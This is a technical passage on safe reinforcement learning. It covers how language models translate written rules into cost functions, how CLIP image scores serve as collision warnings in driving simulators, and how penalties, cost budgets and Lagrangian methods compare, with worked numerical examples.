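where each c is the cost of one step and C is a total that TTCT predicts from the rule's text. TTCT learns both sides of this comparison, and neither is tied to a measured quantity. A model that predicted almost no cost for every step and almost no total would also satisfy it. In the examples that Dong and colleagues published, the costs did rise on the relevant steps, including the lava in the rule above, but the loss does not guarantee this.

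During policy training, TTCT assigns a cost of 1 once the similarity passes a threshold, and a smaller cost between 0 and 1 before then. Dong and colleagues tested it on a 12 × 12 grid and a robot navigation task, with over 200 rules and three constrained learners: PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and FOCOPS. Every episode ended at the first violation, so the average cost is the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule:

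| Task and learner | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Agents trained with TTCT broke the rules less often than agents trained with the true cost in all six comparisons, with similar or better rewards. The hand-written checks behind the true cost penalized the agent only when it broke the rule, while TTCT also penalized steps that led there, so the result doesn't show that TTCT detected violations better. Without that early feedback, TTCT's advantage shrank in most comparisons, and in two it did worse than the true cost. In the grid with FOCOPS, removing the feedback lowered violations slightly but also halved the reward.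 A hand-written cost that rose as the agent used up its allowance would have been a fairer comparison.

The remaining violation rates are also high. The best agents in the grid still broke their rule in 28% of episodes, compared with 88% for an agent that ignored the rules. *From Text to Trajectory* gives TTCT's accuracy as 98%, but the precision was only 81%, so about one alarm in five was false.

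### Having a language model write the cost function

Current language models can judge a described step far better than GPT-3.5 could, but calling one at every step is slow and expensive. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) puts a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 seconds and 1 to 10 cents, while a simple reward function runs in microseconds. At the lower figures, a million training steps would cost $10,000 and take more than 11 days if the calls ran one after another. A language model can instead write a function once, which the learner can run as often as needed. The same paper warns that such functions can look plausible but be wrong.

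Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, added a check for this. Their method, PROCO, learns from recordings that contain no violations, such as those of a robot whose operator always stops it before a collision. The language model receives the meaning of each state variable, the safety rule and an instruction to be stricter than the rule requires. PROCO then tests the resulting function in two stages:

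1. The function must flag all of 100 unsafe examples kept for this purpose.
2. The share of safe recordings that it flags must fall within a range the designer has chosen, so that it is strict but not absurdly so.

If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again. If no candidate passes within the maximum number of attempts, PROCO uses the best one.

The extra strictness helps PROCO find states where no action can prevent a collision, such as when a robot is sliding towards a wall but hasn't touched it yet. PROCO finds these states by simulating what happens next with a learned model of the environment. Flagging the area near the wall means the simulation can look fewer steps ahead, so its errors build up less.

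Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks, counting a task as safe if the average episode had at most ten costly steps. FISOR, one of the three, was safe on no tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the best return in the recordings. Of the other two methods, one rose from 1 safe task to 12 and the other from 2 to 8, and both lost at least half their reward. Removing either the instruction to be strict or the checks led to poor safety. As the language model, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 was less safe.

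Passing the check on 100 unsafe examples is only limited evidence that a function will catch other unsafe states. A function that misses 3% of unsafe states would still flag all 100 about one time in twenty. That chance is higher when the language model can revise its function until it passes, as it can here. The examples may also leave out whole kinds of accident.

Traffic law is a natural source of written rules. A 2025 review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This notation can express order and deadlines, so it suits sequential rules. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes functions that mark the safe region for lane keeping, and a separate controller uses them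 to steer.

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) encoded parts of the UK Highway Code by hand, covering speed, following distance and giving way. They used a vision-language model to supply facts such as whether the road was wet. Each applicable rule scored 1 if the car obeyed it and −1 if it did not, and the average score became part of the reward. Training with this reward raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6% on about 3,600 recorded images. The test projected the effect of each predicted action but did not let the model drive.

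As of late 2026, producing a cost function from a sentence takes little effort, but checking that it is correct is harder. The methods also have not been compared on the same tasks. Xue and colleagues did not compare PROCO with TTCT or with Lou and colleagues' method, and their tasks involved collisions and speed limits rather than rules such as "no more than twice". *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) presents a method that infers a rule from good and bad demonstrations instead of starting with a written one, but tests it only in a small text-based navigation task.

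### One rule and six steps

Suppose the rule is "do not touch lava more than twice", and the agent steps on floor, lava, floor, lava, grass and lava. It breaks the rule at step 6. If every component works correctly, the methods assign these costs:

| Method | 1: floor | 2: lava | 3: floor | 4: lava | 5: grass | 6: lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
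| Lou and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TTCT (invented values) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Code with a one-cell safety margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code that counts touches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues' interpreter also outputs an allowance of 2. The total cost is 3, which exceeds the allowance by 1. At each step, the policy receives the cost so far minus the allowance. This difference starts at −2 and reaches 0 after step 4, which means no touches remain.

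Lou and colleagues' method gives the same costs but no cost budget, because it checks only whether each step resembles the rule. The designer would have to set the budget of 2 separately and change it whenever the rule changed.

A budget of 2 also differs slightly from the rule, because it limits the average over episodes. An agent that touches lava four times in one episode and never in the next averages 2, so it stays within the budget even though it broke the rule in the first episode. Yang and colleagues' measure of violations, which subtracts the budget from the average cost, would be zero here. TTCT and the counting code avoid this problem by assigning a full cost of 1 only when an episode breaks the rule.

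The safety margin that helps PROCO near a wall works poorly on this route, where every cell holds lava or borders it. The strict function flags all six steps, although the agent breaks the rule only at the last one. The counting code is correct, but it gives the agent no warning before step 6.

### How the translation fails

Written rules often have more than one meaning. In the HAZARD-WORLD data, "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once" is labelled as a sequential rule, but it could equally be read as a budget of one. "Touch water less than three times" allows two touches, while "no more than three times" allows three, and a model that confuses them will be off by one in every episode. Legal rules can be even vaguer. The Highway Code tells drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, so Dagda and colleagues had to choose a numerical limit for each kind of road and weather. A designer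 can read and correct a shortened rule or generated code, but can't check by eye the vector that TTCT produces directly from the rule.

A violation can go uncounted when the system misses an object. If the interpreter fails to mark the lava at step 4, it counts two touches instead of three, and the agent appears to have kept the rule. Similarly, if the vision-language model in Dagda and colleagues' system misses a pedestrian, the system treats the rule about giving way as inapplicable and leaves it out of the score. They used that model's output in both training and testing, so their result of zero violations for giving way covers only the pedestrians it detected.

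Some harms are also hard to describe as an object to avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give examples such as spilling a liquid or putting a heavy item on a fragile surface, which can't be defined by a fixed distance from an object. They tested eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone.

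An agent learns little from a violation that the method detects only at the end of a trajectory. In Dong and colleagues' robot task, two of the three learners trained on the true cost broke the rules more often than an agent that ignored them. TTCT helped by assigning costs earlier, but it recognized violations slightly less well once trajectories passed a certain length. With a car, a cost assigned at impact may also come many steps after it was too late to brake.

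## Scoring images against a described collision

A driver needs to know about a collision while there is still time to brake. If a program scores every camera image against the description "two cars have collided with each other on the road", a high score could mean that the scene is unsafe, that a collision is under way or that one is about to happen.

A score that rises only during contact can replace a collision detector. The agent can learn from it by connecting each crash to its earlier actions, but only after many crashes. A score that tracks unsafe scenes can teach caution, though it may also penalize the agent for heavy traffic it did not cause. A score that rises before contact would let the agent learn from near misses.

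It is difficult to anticipate a collision from a single image because the image doesn't show speed. A car 5 metres behind a parked lorry looks the same whether it is stopped or moving forward at 30 km/h, which would put it 0.6 seconds from impact.

### Three accidents in VLM-RL

Huang and colleagues plotted VLM-RL's similarity scores during three accidents in CARLA. The combined score is half the positive similarity minus half the negative similarity.

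| Accident | "The road is clear with no car accidents" | "Two cars have collided…" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into the car ahead | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Side collision | Barely changes | Peaks | Dips |
| Leaving the road | Falls | Falls | Nearly flat |

Both sentences worked as intended only in the rear-end collision, where the scores began to change as the car approached. This is some evidence that the scores can give early warning, but it comes from one approach that ended in a crash. An image of two cars almost touching probably resembles a collision whether or not they then collide, so a fair test would also include cars that stopped in time.

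In the side collision, only the negative sentence's score reflected the contact, so an agent trained on the positive sentence alone would have received almost no signal from the language score.

The language score gave almost no penalty when the car left the road. Huang and colleagues blame the wording, since both sentences are about collisions and don't mention the edge of the road. VLM-RL instead discouraged leaving the road by multiplying the reward by a factor for staying near the lane centre and ending the episode if the car strayed too far.

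### Does a larger model help?

Huang and colleagues also scored one side collision with four sizes of CLIP. The smallest, ViT-B-32, has 86 million parameters, and its combined score stayed close to −0.02 throughout. The largest, ViT-bigG-14, has over a billion, and its score fell to about −0.14 during the collision and recovered as the cars separated. ViT-bigG-14 also divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 squares, while ViT-B-32 divides it into 49, so a small car may fill only one of ViT-B-32's squares.

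The agent never received the full size of that drop, because VLM-RL treats every score below −0.03 as −0.03 before rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. A score of −0.14 therefore becomes 0, while the small model's −0.02 becomes 0.33. The larger model still gives a clearer signal, but the agent can't distinguish a score just below the cut-off from one far below it.

VLM-RL multiplies the rescaled score by the maximum speed to get a target speed, then rewards the car for driving close to that target. This partly solves the problem of the single image, because the image only has to show that the scene is risky, and the car's sensors supply its speed. In one recorded approach to a stationary car, the reward stayed near zero while the agent kept its speed, and it was highest once the agent had stopped. When the agent moved off again with the obstacle still ahead, the reward dropped sharply.

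A score can therefore be useful without predicting a collision. But if it stays low on ordinary roads, the target speed is near zero and the car learns to stand still. This may have happened with the second-largest model, ViT-H-14, whose agent had the lowest collision rate but averaged only about 2 km/h. The next size down, ViT-L-14, produced the fastest agent and the most collisions. The smallest model's agent completed about as many routes as the largest model's, but drove more slowly.

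Driving results did not improve steadily with model size, even though the largest model responded most clearly to the recorded collision. The cut-offs could be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues chose −0.03 and 0 by experiment, and a range that suits one model's typical scores may not suit another's.

### Contact under way

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming's *Seeing Before Colliding* presented a CLIP score as an advance warning of collisions. Their framework, VLM-Safe-RL, compared images of a simulated race car with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In a plot of a single drive, the score rose several steps before the simulator recorded a collision. They reported that a confidence value derived from CLIP's scores predicted danger with an AUC of 0.82 on one track and 0.78 on another, and described this as held-out validation.

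In September, Tetteh and Fleming published *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, about a framework with the same name. They do not cite their June paper, but many of the training results are identical, and the MetaDrive figures they attribute to "an earlier evaluation" match June's in two of three settings. The September paper in effect re-examines the same work, and this time they found no evidence of advance warning.

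AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of events detected against the share of false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pre-collision frame scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary frame, with ties counting as half. Suppose two frames just before a collision score 0.63 and 0.61, and three ordinary frames score 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59. The pre-collision frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless score has an AUC of about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to be lower before a collision.

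The June figures of 0.82 and 0.78 measure how well the confidence value identified frames with contact already under way. Its formula is

κ = |2σ(s(m − c)) − 1|

Here m is the *margin*, the average similarity to the positive sentences minus the average similarity to the negative ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The centre c is a typical margin, and s controls how quickly κ rises as the margin moves away from c.

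Because of the absolute value, κ measures how unusual a frame is rather than how dangerous it is. On the harder track, c was 0.0195 and s was 184. The median frame with contact had a margin of 0.0144, which gives κ = 0.44. A frame that looked unusually safe, with a margin of 0.0246, would also get κ = 0.44.

Tetteh and Fleming fitted c and s to the same 25,000 frames per track on which they measured the AUC, so the result was in-sample. With the default c and s, the AUC was 0.13 on the easier track and 0.34 on the harder one. CLIP did respond to contact, since frames with contact had lower margins. On the easier track, reversing the sign of the margin gave an AUC of 0.87, which was higher than that of the fitted confidence and required no fitting.

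A high AUC can also come with many false alarms when collisions are rare. Only 83 of the 25,000 frames on the easier track showed contact. Flagging frames at a confidence threshold of 0.2 caught 82 of them but also produced more than 4,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the flagged frames showed contact.

### Contact ahead

Tetteh and Fleming tested anticipation on the harder track with two groups of policies, one trained with CLIP's bonus and one without. Each group contributed 180 drives. They excluded the steps with contact and labelled each remaining step by whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The simulator runs at 25 steps per second, so the longest window is 1.6 seconds.

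They tested four signals: the positive score, the negative score, the margin and the confidence value. They used each signal both raw and standardized within each drive, which removes differences between drives in their general score level. Four signals, two versions, two groups of policies and six windows give 96 AUC values. The table shows the lowest and highest for each signal.

| Signal | As it was | Standardized within each drive |
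|---|---|---|
| Positive score | 0.149–0.398 | 0.322–0.465 |
| Negative score | 0.199–0.452 | 0.348–0.462 |
| Margin | 0.173–0.320 | 0.356–0.493 |
| Confidence value | 0.172–0.320 | 0.371–0.497 |

All 96 values lie between 0.149 and 0.497, so every signal was lower on average before contact. This includes the negative score, even though one of its sentences described being about to crash. As a control, Tetteh and Fleming used the number of steps since the start of the drive, which reached 0.512 to 0.614 and so gave more warning than CLIP did.

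An AUC well below 0.5 is still informative, so a designer might consider reversing the score. Of the 96 reversed values, 66 did better than the clock. But the standardized values lie closer to 0.5, which suggests that much of the effect came from differences between drives. Tetteh and Fleming had decided beforehand to count standardized confidence as evidence of anticipation only if its AUC was at least 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps. After reversal, its AUC was at most 0.519 for the policies trained with CLIP. For the others, it reached 0.581 at 20 steps and 0.563 at 40.

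They also compared the negative score with the simulator's cost at different time offsets. A warning should correlate most strongly with the cost a few steps later, but the correlation was nearly the same for the cost 10 steps earlier and 20 steps later. For the policies trained without CLIP, it stayed between −0.359 and −0.349.

The positive and negative scores may have fallen together because a barrier filling the camera's view looks less like any scene with a racing car. Scores in Huang and colleagues' work followed a similar pattern when the car left the road. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason to plot each similarity as well as the difference between them.

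The test is strong evidence against the June claim on the track where Tetteh and Fleming made it, but weaker evidence about image scores in general. They used ViT-B/32, the size of CLIP that barely responded to Huang and colleagues' side collision. Their cars never completed a stage of the route, so the collisions came from a narrow range of driving. They did not measure lead time in MetaDrive, where the June paper had attributed several steps of warning to merging traffic.

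Their training method averaged the negative score over whole drives before using it to adjust the penalty on cost. Averaging discards the timing that a warning depends on, so a better model alone would not have fixed their use of the score.

### The trouble with "no"

VLM-RL's positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents". If the word "no" has little effect on how CLIP encodes this sentence, the encoding partly describes a road with car accidents, and a crash could raise the positive similarity when it should lower it. Subtracting the negative similarity would then cancel some of the signal from the crash.

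CLIP's training captions provide little information about what "no" means, because people usually caption a photograph with what it shows rather than what it lacks. A caption that mentions an accident therefore probably accompanies a picture of one. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem and found that models like CLIP often performed no better than chance. Training CLIP further on synthetic captions containing negation improved its results.

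The side collision, in which the positive similarity barely changed, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In the rear-end collision, the positive similarity fell as it should, perhaps because "the road is clear" outweighed the rest of the sentence. To test the explanation, a designer could score the same crash images against "the road is clear", "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "the road is clear with car accidents". If the last two give nearly the same scores, the word "no" has little effect on them.

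It is easy to use negation by accident when describing safety. One of Tetteh and Fleming's positive sentences for the race car is "the car is driving efficiently without collisions". They also tried three sets of sentences in MetaDrive, one of which included "no imminent collision", and found no clear difference in the results. But the sets differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether negation matters. Describing what is visible, such as "an empty lane ahead" instead of "no collision", avoids the problem because CLIP can match the words to something in the image rather than to an absence.

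### Writing the description during training

A fixed sentence about two cars can't describe a child stepping off the kerb. In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues keep VLM-RL's two sentences and add a new one when the camera shows certain kinds of road user:

1. YOLOv8, a fast object detector, searches the front camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including elephants and giraffes. If it finds none, only the two fixed sentences affect the score.
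2. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL, a larger vision-language model, receives the last few frames and the detected objects. It writes a description of the current risk, such as "a cyclist is directly ahead on the road". Huang and colleagues supplied ten sample descriptions that it could use or adapt.
3. CLIP compares the current image with this description and with the fixed positive sentence. Half the difference between the two similarities is added to the score from the fixed pair.
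4. The combined score sets a target speed, as in VLM-RL.

The detector does not trigger the larger model for cars, because Huang and colleagues rely on the fixed sentences and a view from above for conflicts between vehicles. It still triggered the larger model on about 11% of frames in sparse scenes and 66% in dense traffic.

Large vision-language models take roughly 0.5 to 2 seconds to respond, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. DriveVLM-RL therefore stores images and scores them in a separate process while the agent keeps driving. The policy learns mainly from steps that already have a score. Huang and colleagues discard the detector and both vision-language models after training, so the finished car doesn't depend on them while driving, although slow or mistaken descriptions can distort what the policy learns during training.

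With several frames, Qwen3-VL can distinguish a pedestrian walking into the road from one standing still. But CLIP still scores a single image, so motion affects the reward only through the wording of the description.

Another weakness of the scoring is that Qwen3-VL writes each description to fit the image, so CLIP should find a good match whether or not the scene is dangerous. "A pedestrian is waiting on the pavement" could fit a harmless scene as well as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" fits a dangerous one, and DriveVLM-RL would subtract a similar amount for both. The description may then do little more than slow the car whenever a person is in view, which is sensible driving but could be achieved with the detector alone. Training an agent with a fixed reduction in target speed whenever the detector finds someone would show how much the description adds.

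### Training without a collision penalty

DriveVLM-RL normally gives the agent a large negative reward for a collision. Huang and colleagues set this penalty to zero to test whether the agent could learn caution from the descriptions without it. They report that the agent still learned to avoid collisions "through semantic risk reasoning alone".

Even without the penalty, the agent has a reason to avoid crashing. As with LORD, the remaining reward is never negative, so if a collision ends the episode, the agent loses all the reward it would have received afterwards.

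Huang and colleagues also report that DriveVLM-RL had the lowest rate of collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists of the methods they compared. This is encouraging for the use of written descriptions, but three training runs per method are too few to establish the improvement. The agent still had some collisions while it learned, so this kind of training needs a simulator.

### Checks to run before training

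Testing a score takes much less time than training on it. Tetteh and Fleming's version of CLIP took about 7 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, so it could score 10,000 images in just over a minute. One of their training runs on the race track took about 20 hours.

The test images should include ordinary driving, contact, the seconds before contact and near misses in which the car stopped in time. They should also cover each important hazard, including any that the sentences don't mention. With these images, a designer can run several checks:

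- Calculate one AUC for contact under way and another for contact ahead, using drives that played no part in choosing the sentences or settings. A good result for contact is not evidence of anticipation.
- Compare the score with simple alternatives, such as the time since the start of the drive, the distance to the nearest object or the output of an object detector. If one of these works as well, the sentence adds little.
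- Count false alarms at the rate at which collisions really occur. A test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images will make precision look much better than it will be on the road.
- Plot the positive and negative similarities separately for each kind of accident, which would expose failures like the one when VLM-RL's car left the road.
- Remove or reverse each negated phrase and see whether the scores change.
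- Inspect the number that reaches the agent after any rescaling, cut-offs and averaging. In Tetteh and Fleming's lead-time drives with the CLIP-trained policies, the rescaled negative score averaged 0.626 with a standard deviation of only 0.0065, so it was almost a constant.

The designer should repeat these checks during training, because the policy changes which images the model receives. For example, an agent that learns to drive close behind lorries will produce many images that were rare in the original test set, and a score that worked on ordinary traffic may fail on them.

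## Choosing between a penalty, a cost budget and a safety filter

Once a program can mark unsafe steps with a cost, the designer must choose how to use it. A penalty subtracts the cost from the reward, which makes unsafe behaviour less attractive. A cost budget limits the expected total cost, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A safety filter instead uses a safety test to block dangerous actions just before the agent carries them out.

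Penalties and budgets shape what the agent learns, so they provide no protection if training goes badly. A filter can stop a badly trained agent from crashing, but it requires much more information about the vehicle and its surroundings.

### Writing the penalty and the budget

Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let C(π) be its expected total cost per episode. With a penalty, the agent's task is to

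maximise R(π) − w · C(π)

where the weight w is the number of reward points that the designer deducts for each unit of cost. If a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, C(π) is the probability of a collision and w is the penalty for crashing.

With a budget, the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget.

The *Lagrangian* connects the two:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

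The bracketed term is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of excess. If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing λ lowers L without limit. If it stays within budget, the minimum of L is R(π), reached at λ = 0. Finding the policy with the highest minimum L over λ therefore solves the budgeted problem.

For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that a penalty of w = λ would produce. An ordinary learner can be trained on this problem by giving it r − λc at each step, where r is the reward and c is the cost. A constrained learner also adjusts λ as it trains, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

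### Three speeds and a 5% budget

Suppose a car can make each trip in one of three ways. The table shows the average score per trip at three sizes of collision penalty:

| Choice | Reward | Collision risk | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 1% | 5.8 | 5 | −1 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 10% | 8 | 0 | −60 |

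Driving fast earns 4 points more than driving slowly and adds 9 percentage points of risk, so the two tie at a penalty of 4 / 0.09, or about 44. Driving slowly ties with parking at 6 / 0.01 = 600. The best policy is to drive fast if the penalty is below about 44, drive slowly if it is between 44 and 600, and park if it is higher.

A designer who would accept a 5% risk can't get it by tuning this penalty. Raising the penalty from 44 to 45 cuts the best policy's risk from 10% to 1%, and no penalty guarantees that its risk will fall in between.

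A budget of 5% gives a different answer. Driving slowly on every trip would leave most of the budget unused, so the best policy drives fast on some trips. If p is the share of fast trips, the risk is

0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05

which gives p = 4/9. The car drives fast on four trips in nine, slowly on the other five, and earns (4 × 10 + 5 × 6) / 9, or about 7.8 points a trip. At a penalty of exactly 400/9, this mixture ties for the best score, but so do driving fast every time, driving slowly every time and every other mixture of the two. No fixed penalty singles out the mixture the designer wants.

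The problem arises because the car has few options. If it could also drive at a medium speed that earned 8.5 points at a 5% risk, it would choose that speed under any penalty between 30 and 62.5. A real throttle offers many speeds, so a penalty can often produce intermediate risks, but the designer would still have to find the penalty that produces a 5% risk.

### Can a reward express every goal?

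Researchers disagree about whether constraints add anything fundamental. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, a cost budget is at most a convenient way to find a suitable reward.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argued that constrained problems are fundamentally different from ordinary decision problems. An ordinary problem with a finite number of states and actions always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained problem may not, as the three-speed car shows. Szepesvári used the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one can find the right multiplier, combine the objective and constraints into one reward, and solve the result. An ordinary learner given that reward could return a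 policy without random choices, which can't be optimal if the constrained problem requires them.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked a broader question about which tasks a *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They considered three ways to define a task:

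- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a similar ranking of trajectories

For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a reward when one exists and report when none does.

One counterexample has two states and two actions. In driving terms, a car passes two junctions and can either make a full stop or skip it at each. The designer accepts stopping at both junctions or skipping just one of the stops, but not skipping both. The designer wants the three acceptable policies to tie for the best score. But if they do, skipping the stop is an optimal action at each junction, so the unacceptable policy of skipping both is optimal too.

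The designer can get around this limit in two ways. If the acceptable policies don't have to tie, a small penalty for each skipped stop ranks all three above the fourth. The designer could also record in the state whether the car has already skipped a stop, and penalise only the second skip. This is the same remedy as adding a count of lava touches to the state.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues re-examined these counterexamples. In one of them, the two policies that the reward fails to separate differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so they behave identically in practice. The researchers set out to specify what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) takes a similar approach to three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those in which the designer cares about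 risk as well as the average.

### Zero duality gap

One theorem seems to favour the single reward. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best reward available within the budget, so the lowest D(λ) is the tightest upper limit on that reward. The difference between the two is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

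The three-speed car meets both conditions, since standing still has no risk. With a 5% budget, D(λ) takes these values:

| λ | Best policy | R − λC | D(λ) = R − λC + 0.05λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | Fast | 8 | 9 |
| 44.4 | Fast, slow or any mixture | 5.56 | 7.78 |
| 100 | Slow | 5 | 10 |

The lowest value is 7.78, exactly what the best mixture earns. The multiplier at that point also measures how much more the car could earn by taking more risk. Loosening the budget from 5% to 6% would earn it another 0.44 points a trip.

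If an agent mixes two policies, its expected reward and cost are averages of theirs, weighted by the proportions of the mix. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The proof uses this concavity to show that the duality gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues extended the result approximately to neural networks, provided the network can closely approximate any policy.

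Two years later, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presented a task that no fixed weighting solves. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the task by always choosing between its two options with equal probability, because it then spends a third of its time at the base and a third in each region.

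If weights replace the two requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in one region and λ₂ for each step in the other.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent moves to that region and never leaves.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

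The two results are compatible because zero duality gap concerns the best *value*, while the monitoring task concerns the *policy* that a learner finds. At λ = 44.4, the three-speed car's Lagrangian is 10 − 44.4 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 7.78 if it always drives fast, which breaks the budget. It is also 7.78 if the car always drives slowly, which leaves most of the budget unused. The right mixture also reaches 7.78, but so do many wrong policies, and maximising the Lagrangian alone does not favour the right mixture over them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that every solution to a constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but policies that are not solutions may maximise it too.

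Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy wins equally often, so a player can't work out what to do just from knowing the opponent's best strategy. Picking at random is still the only strategy that the opponent can't exploit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solved the problem by making the multipliers an input to the policy and updating them while the agent operates. The multipliers then record which regions the agent has neglected. They tested this in a simulation with four regions that required between 5% and 20% of the agent's time. All 100 runs met every requirement, although no single setting of the multipliers gave a policy that could.

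### When the difference matters

A fixed weight fails only when the designer wants a mixture. In the monitoring task the designer does want one, since an agent that watches one region forever has not done its job. A mixture is much harder to justify for a car. Anyone who thinks a crash is worse than losing 44.4 points should prefer driving slowly on every trip, and anyone who thinks it is less bad should prefer driving fast on every trip. Someone who puts the harm at exactly 44.4 points has no preference between slow driving, fast driving and a mixture, so the mixture is best only because the designer set the limit at 5%.

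Random choices can also raise questions of accountability, and Szepesvári gives autonomous driving as an example. After a crash, the manufacturer would have to explain that the car was driving fast because of a random draw. If the three-speed car has to make the same choice on every trip, its best option within the 5% budget is to drive slowly, and the reward falls from 7.8 to 6. In larger problems, even checking whether a policy without random choices can meet the constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

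The practical argument for budgets is stronger than the theoretical one. Paternain and colleagues argue that finding the right penalty weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because there is no simple relationship between a weight and the behaviour it produces. Stating a limit is often much easier, but not if the cost has no clear unit. A budget on CLIP similarity, for example, would be as hard to choose as a penalty.

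### Averages that hide disasters

A budget limits only the average, so a policy can offset dangerous trips with safe ones. The three-speed mixture meets a 5% budget, but the passenger faces a 10% risk on four trips in nine. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make this objection to CMDPs in general, arguing that an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with behaviour that is too cautious the rest of the time.

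The offsetting can also occur between unrelated situations. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts each episode on the left or on the right. Starting on the right adds 1 to a safety score. If the agent starts on the left, it can earn a reward by moving right, but this subtracts 1 from the score. The average score must not fall below zero. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the agent may move in a quarter of them. If only 60% do, it may move in two-thirds of them. The agent takes more risks in the same left-hand state because it starts on the right more often. By the same logic, adding quiet rural trips to a car's schedule would let it drive more dangerously in town.

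One reply is to apply the limit in every state, so that the chance of a collision during the rest of the trip must stay below 5% wherever the car is. A car that had just decided to drive fast would face a 10% risk and break this rule, so it would have to drive slowly. Under the tighter rule, the car scores 1.8 points less per trip than it does with the mixture.

Another option is to limit a probability. In an example from Pascal Poupart's slides on constrained reinforcement learning (*Lecture 10*, 2025), the goal is to arrive as early as possible with a collision probability of at most β. This is the same as an ordinary cost budget if the cost only records whether a trip had a collision, but not if it measures how bad the damage is.

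A *tail-risk* constraint limits the average cost of the worst trips. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 5% level, it is the average over the worst 5% of trips. These invented policies all cause the same average damage:

| Damage | Average | Trips with damage above 10 | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every trip | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 100 on one trip in 100 | 1 | 1% | 20 |
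| 400 on one trip in 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 20 |

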